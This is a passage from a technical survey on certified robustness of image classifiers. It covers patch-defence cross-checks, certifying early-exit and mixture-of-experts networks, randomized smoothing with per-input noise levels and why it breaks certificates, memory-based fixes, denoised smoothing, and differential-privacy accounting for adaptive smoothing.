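| ImageNet, 3% | 81.55 | 54.63 | 35.48 | 59.51 | 70.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.4% | 98.97 | 94.03 | 78.75 | 96.14 | 97.59 |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 98.70 | 88.71 | 67.73 | 91.57 | 94.71 |

R₁ alone guarantees the correct label on 61.86 per cent of ImageNet images for the smaller patch. The cross-check extends protection to another 6 per cent, where any patch that changes the label triggers a warning. However, 17.2 per cent of images have a guaranteed label but no guarantee against warnings, so an attacker may be able to force one. This matters if a warning stops the system or sends the image to a person.

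The analysis of patch positions contributes less than the basic cross-check. On ImageNet with the smaller patch, this analysis raises the detection figure from 65.19 to 67.84 per cent and leaves the other two guarantees unchanged.

The comparison with ViP slightly favours CrossCert. ViP certifies detection only for images that trigger no warning when unaltered. CrossCert also counts images where R₁ has a certificate but R₂ disagrees on the unaltered image, which therefore triggers a warning. A defence that always warned would satisfy the definition of certified detection for every image, so the most informative column is the one for a guaranteed label without a warning. ViP's detection does not provide that guarantee.

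### Networks that decide when to stop

An early-exit network makes a routing decision inside a single network. It has output layers, called exits, at several depths and typically stops at the first exit whose confidence reaches a threshold, so easy inputs take less computation. *Bridging Efficiency and Safety* (Elboher, Raviv et al., 2025) addresses the formal verification of such networks and identifies this conditional execution as a new difficulty.

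The same difficulty arises here as in a cascade. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the first exit labels x "ship" with a confidence of 0.95. A certifier proves that this exit predicts "ship" throughout the ball, but its confidence may drop to 0.85 at some point there. The network would then continue to the second exit, which may predict "truck". If x itself leaves at the second exit, an attacker can instead try to raise the first exit's confidence in a wrong label from 0.88 to 0.9.

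To certify the label y, one has to prove that whichever exit answers at any z in the ball gives y. It is enough to show two things about each exit before the last:

- Its confidence in any label other than y stays below the threshold throughout the ball.
- If its confidence in y can also fall below the threshold, the later exits satisfy the same requirements, and the last exit gives y.

If some exit's confidence in y stays above the threshold throughout the ball, one can ignore every exit after it.

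This condition is easier to check than its counterpart for a cascade. An exit's confidence is an ordinary output of the network, so interval or linear bounds can limit it over the whole ball. A cascade stops based on a certifier's result, so proving that this result stays the same requires bounding the certifier's own computation.

A mixture of experts uses a small network, the gate, to decide which of several subnetworks, the experts, process an input. If the gate picks a single expert, the argument for ACE applies. One certifies the gate's choice and the chosen expert's label, and the system is robust within the smaller of the two certified radii. If a network has gates in many layers, the proof has to cover the choice made at each one.

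Some gates blend the experts' scores instead, but the experts' certificates still don't apply to the mixture. Suppose one expert always gives label A and the other always gives B, with equally strong scores. Both are robust at any radius, yet the mixture changes its label where the larger gate weight shifts from one expert to the other.

### One certificate for the whole combination

The remaining option is to certify the combined system as a single classifier. Many certified ensembles do this by averaging their members' class scores. Mangal and colleagues describe certifying the average with either interval bounds or randomized smoothing. Both methods are sound because they certify the label that the ensemble returns. But one can no longer combine arbitrary classifiers with their existing certifiers. Interval bounds require the members' weights, and smoothing requires running every member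 on many noisy inputs.

Averaging also helps smoothing directly. According to *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2022), averaging reduces the variance of the members' outputs, which makes the winning class more likely under noise and the runner-up less likely. This increases the certified radii much more than running a single network on more noisy copies would.

Smoothing works with any base classifier, so in principle one could smooth an early-exit network, a mixture of experts or even a cascade. The guarantee would then apply to the label that the whole system returns most often on noisy copies of the input, regardless of which component produced each answer. For a cascade, each noisy copy would also require running the stages' certifiers. If a stage used smoothing with 100,000 samples, 100,000 noisy copies would require ten billion passes through that stage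 for one image.

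## Randomized smoothing with settings chosen per input

Randomized smoothing can produce the same kind of false certificate without an explicit cascade. The smoothing certificate is derived for noise with the same standard deviation σ at every input. Each value of σ defines a different smoothed classifier, even with the same underlying network. A system that picks σ separately for each input is therefore choosing among many classifiers, and each certificate covers only the classifier picked for that input.

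Choosing σ for each input is useful because a small σ rules out large certified radii, a large σ lowers accuracy, and the best σ differs a lot from one image to the next. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, cite CIFAR-10 figures in which raising σ from 0.12 to 1 cut the accuracy on cats from 67 to 22 per cent.

### An example with two noise levels

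In this example, inputs are points on the number line, and the base classifier returns B between −0.5 and 0.5 and A everywhere else. For each input, the system smooths the classifier with either σ = 0.25 or σ = 1, whichever gives the larger certified radius. With two labels, the radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the winning label's share of the vote. We assume p is known exactly.

| Input | With σ = 0.25 | With σ = 1 | System's output |
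|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B, share 95.4%, radius 0.42 | A, share 61.7%, radius 0.30 | B, radius 0.42 |
| 0.3 | B, share 78.7%, radius 0.20 | A, share 63.3%, radius 0.34 | A, radius 0.34 |

The two inputs are 0.3 apart, so each lies within the other's certified radius, yet the system gives them different labels. Both certificates are therefore false for the system, although each is true of the smoothed classifier it came from. The classifier with σ = 0.25 labels both inputs B, and the one with σ = 1 labels both A.

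The mistake is easy to make because the formula for the radius can still be applied to each input on its own. Five years after the first methods with per-input settings appeared, *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) still warned that the certified input and its altered version must go through the same smoothed classifier, with the same noise distribution.

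### Optimising the noise for each image

*Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) optimises σ for each image. The procedure starts from the σ used in training, estimates the certified radius from as little as one noisy copy, and moves σ in the direction that increases the radius. After up to several hundred steps, it runs the usual certification with 100,000 noisy copies at the final σ. The network doesn't change, and the time per CIFAR-10 image rises only slightly, from 1.6 seconds to about 1.8.

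They also tried optimising σ during training. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Each figure is the best result over several training values of σ.

| Data | Network trained on | Fixed σ | σ optimised for certification | σ optimised for training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | noisy images | 40.1 | 47.8 | 50.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial examples | 46.7 | 52.1 | 52.8 |
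| ImageNet | noisy images | 49.0 | 53.6 | 58.4 |
| ImageNet | adversarial examples | 54.6 | 57.4 | 58.8 |

The abstract reports improvements over the strongest baseline of 9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 6 per cent on ImageNet. By the figures given here, the gains are 6.1 and 4.2 points, which are still large for a method that can work with an existing network.

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary certificate does not apply to their system, because it may choose a different σ for a nearby input. They say they aim to keep the label that the starting σ gives and increase only the radius, but that would not make the certificate valid. In the example, with a starting σ of 0.25, the input 0.8 gets the label A, and switching to σ = 1 raises its radius from 0.30 to 0.57. The input 0.4 lies within that larger radius but gets the label B.

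### A memory of past answers

To restore soundness, Alfarra and colleagues add a memory. The system stores every input it has answered, with its label and its certified ball. It compares each new input with all the stored balls that have a different label:

- If the new input lies inside a stored ball, it gets the stored label, and its own ball shrinks to fit inside the stored one.
- If the new input lies outside but the two balls overlap, the new ball shrinks until they no longer do.

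Stored balls with different labels therefore never overlap, and no later answer can contradict an earlier certificate.

The labels now depend on the order of the queries. If the system in the example receives 0 first, it stores B with radius 0.42, and 0.3 then also gets B. If it receives 0.3 first, it stores A with radius 0.34, and 0 then gets A. An attacker who can send one query in advance can therefore choose the label of somebody else's unaltered picture. Súkeník and colleagues raise this objection against an earlier method that also stores regions, and think the memory used by Alfarra and colleagues has the same problems. They give the example of a face-recognition camera at the entrance to a high-security building. The camera would have to keep the same memory for its whole working life, because a restart would let attackers exploit answers from the previous session.

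Each query increases the storage needed and the number of comparisons for the next query. The system also has to answer each query before it can answer the next, so it cannot process inputs in parallel.

A more basic problem is that the memory protects a natural input only if the system has already answered that input, so it doesn't help anyone who receives only altered inputs. Suppose the first query is 0.3, which an attacker made from the natural input 0. The system returns A with a radius of 0.34, which covers 0. If the user had sent 0 instead, the memory would also have been empty, and the system would have returned B. The memory makes later answers agree with the A already given, but this doesn't show what the system would have answered if it had received the natural input first.

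In their experiments, Alfarra and colleagues found no two test images with different labels whose certified balls overlapped, so the figures in the table would be the same without the memory. They explain this partly by the large distances between images compared with the radii. The figures also don't measure how often an altered image inside a ball would have received a different σ and a different label, because a test set contains hardly any pairs of images that close together. Measuring this would take an attack like the one on cascades, aimed at the choice of σ.

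### How fast the noise level may change

Súkeník and colleagues asked whether a certificate could hold without a memory if σ varied somewhat between inputs. Suppose the system uses σ₀ at x₀ and σ₁ at a neighbour x₁. The certificate is based only on the share p_A of noisy copies of x₀ that the base classifier labels A, so it must hold for the worst base classifier with that share. If σ₀ and σ₁ are equal, that classifier has a flat boundary, which leads to the usual radius. If σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, the worst classifier gives the other label inside a ball, and if σ₁ is larger, it gives the other label outside a ball.

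In high dimensions, even a small change in σ can void the guarantee, including when x₁ and x₀ are the same picture. A noise vector with N independent values has a length close to σ√N, and the relative spread around that length shrinks as N grows. For a CIFAR-10 picture, N is 3,072. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, give or take 0.35, while noise with σ = 0.45 has a length of about 24.9, give or take 0.32. The two sets of noisy copies therefore form separate shells around the picture. A base classifier could give A on almost all of the outer shell and B on almost all of the inner one, so a high vote share for A at σ = 0.5 guarantees nothing about the vote at σ = 0.45.

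Súkeník and colleagues turn this into a limit. When σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, the vote share at x₀ cannot certify x₁, however close it is, if

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−ln(1 − p_A)/N)).

The table gives the lowest ratio allowed by a slightly tighter version of the same result.

| Vote share p_A | MNIST (N = 784) | CIFAR-10 (N = 3,072) | ImageNet (N = 196,608) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
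| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |

The permitted drop in the noise level σ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the input dimension. N is 250 times larger for ImageNet than for MNIST, so at p_A = 0.999 the permitted drop falls from 9.2 to 0.6 per cent. These limits apply to two inputs that are almost no distance apart. If the inputs are farther apart, their noise levels must be even closer.

To obtain a certificate, Súkeník and colleagues require that σ change at a limited rate r, so that

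|ln σ(x₀) − ln σ(x₁)| ≤ r·‖x₀ − x₁‖.

At each distance R, the certifier then checks the smallest and largest σ the rule allows, σ₀·e^(−rR) and σ₀·e^(rR), and certifies the largest radius at which both still pass. Certifying a radius of 1 on CIFAR-10 with p_A = 0.999 requires r to be below about 0.048, and the experiments used 0.01 and 0.02. At r = 0.01, σ can change by only about 1 per cent over a distance of 1. The resulting radius is provably never larger than the one a fixed σ₀ would give with the same vote share, so the only possible benefit is a better σ₀ at each input.

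Súkeník and colleagues tested their own rule, which raises σ for an image that is far from its 20 nearest training images, on the assumption that such an image is also far from a decision boundary. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the rule certified more images than a fixed σ when the base σ was 0.12 or 0.25, and generally fewer at 0.50. Accuracy on natural images did not change significantly. On ImageNet, the calculation was too numerically unstable to use. They conclude that smoothing with a varying σ seems to have limited potential.

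### Certifying the choice of noise level

The limit applies only when two inputs use different values of σ. If σ is constant throughout the ball around x, every input in the ball goes through the same smoothed classifier, so the ordinary certificate is valid whatever the value of σ outside the ball. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses this fact. One network picks σ from a short list, a second classifies the image with that σ, and smoothing certifies both. As in ACES, the system is robust within the smaller of the two certified radii.

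In the number-line example, the system switches from σ = 0.25 to σ = 1 at about 0.18. The certified radius at 0 is then min(0.18, 0.42) = 0.18, and the label changes at that distance.

The network that picks σ needs its own noise, and Sun and colleagues set its level at least as high as the largest σ on the list so that the certified radius for the choice of σ doesn't limit the final radius. To train the network, they certify each training image at every σ on the list, with only 100 noisy copies each time, and use the best σ as the label. On CIFAR-10 they report relative improvements in certified accuracy over earlier input-dependent methods of 15.6, 20.0 and 15.7 per cent at ℓ2 radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. On ImageNet they report 8.6, 17.1 and 9.1 per cent at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The system takes about 60 per cent more computation than ordinary smoothing. Unlike the memory's guarantee,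 this certificate also holds at a received input, because it covers the choice of σ for every natural input within the radius.

### Preprocessing inside the noise

Smoothing can also cover a whole sequence of steps if the noise comes first. In denoised smoothing, the base classifier is

f(x + δ) = classify(denoise(x + δ)),

where δ is Gaussian noise with one fixed σ. The usual certificate therefore covers the denoiser as well.

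*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced the method, placing a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier, which needed no retraining. The method could also protect an online image-recognition service whose network the user cannot see. With access to the network, the results came close to those of a classifier trained on noisy images, but without access they fell short. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the specially trained denoiser with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. Combined with a standard classifier, it certified 71 per cent accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with no further training of either model. This was 14 percentage points above the best previous result by any method and 30 percentage points above the original denoised smoothing.

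The steps inside f can adapt to the noisy copy in any way, but they don't have access to the picture without the noise. So they can't, for example, add less noise to the part of the picture that matters.

### Adding up several noisy measurements

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) makes such decisions possible by measuring the picture several times, adding noise each time. It accounts for these measurements using differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. A procedure is differentially private if its output has nearly the same distribution for any two neighbouring datasets. The method puts the picture in place of the dataset and treats all pictures within the attack distance as neighbours. If the labels of noisy copies have nearly the same distribution for x and z, the most frequent label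 cannot change.

For Gaussian noise, a single number μ = r/σ describes how easily one can tell apart two pictures at distance r from one noisy measurement. Two rules make it useful. Processing the measurement afterwards cannot increase μ. And if a second measurement follows the first, the total is

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂²),

even if the first result determines what the second one measures. After k measurements with noise levels σ₁ to σ_k, the certified ℓ2 radius is therefore

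R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2·√(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²)).

This is the usual radius for a single σ, where 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k². Suppose a system makes two measurements with σ₁ = σ₂ = 0.707. Together they count as one measurement with σ = 0.5, so vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give a radius of 0.64. Ignoring the first measurement and treating its result as a fixed setting would overstate the radius as 0.91.

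The rule does not extend to a σ computed from the picture itself, because such a choice can flip at an arbitrarily small change to the picture, and no finite μ accounts for that. When the choice is based on a noisy measurement, a slight change to the picture makes it only slightly more or less likely. Adapting σ in this way does not reduce the radius, because averaging two independent measurements with σ = 0.707 would also be equivalent to one measurement with σ = 0.5.

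### Masks against ℓ∞ attacks

Lyu and colleagues use the first measurement to compute a mask, which gives each pixel value a weight between 0 and 1. The second measurement covers only the masked picture. An attacker who may change every value by up to r can move the masked picture by an ℓ2 distance of at most r·‖w‖, where w is the vector of weights. If the mask keeps a quarter of the d values and blanks the rest, ‖w‖ is half of √d, so half the noise gives the same μ. With σ₁ = σ₂ = 0.707, the noise in the second measurement drops to 0.354. Averaging the two measurements leaves noise of about 0.32 on the kept values, compared with 0.5 for ordinary smoothing with the same guarantee. The blanked values have more noise, 0.707, so the mask has to keep the right values. The method has no advantage under an ℓ2 limit, because an attacker could concentrate the whole change on the values that the mask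 keeps.

To test this, Lyu and colleagues pasted CIFAR-10 images onto larger, irrelevant backgrounds. The table shows percentage accuracy on natural images with σ = 0.5.

| Side of the whole picture, in pixels | Fixed σ | Varying σ (Súkeník and colleagues) | Two measurements with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (no background) | 63.6 | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| 48 | 64.3 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| 64 | 63.0 | 45.1 | 69.9 |
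| 96 | 56.6 | 10.8 | 69.8 |

The collapse in the third column fits the theory that a varying σ works poorly in high dimensions. It may also have happened because that rule raises σ for pictures far from the training images, and a large unfamiliar background puts every picture far away. All these figures come from 200 test images, so differences of a few points mean little.

The backgrounds favour a method that discards irrelevant pixels. So does the task of detecting an open mouth in a randomly cropped photograph of a face, where the mask raised certified accuracy from 45.0 to 79.3 per cent at σ = 0.5 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004 (about 1/255). On unmodified ImageNet pictures the gains were much smaller, from 48.9 to 50.5 per cent at a radius of 0.001 and, with σ = 1, from 21.7 to 23.1 per cent at 0.005. Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture also took 26 seconds instead of 12, so the case for using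 the composition rule on ordinary photographs is weaker than the case for the rule itself.

Other researchers have since applied the same accounting to longer procedures. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts a diffusion model from pure noise and steers it towards the received picture over many steps, each using a noisy measurement of it. The amount of noise at each step can depend on earlier steps, as long as the total μ stays below a limit fixed in advance. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends the certificate to training and use together, so it can cover an attacker who alters both the training data and the picture to be classified.
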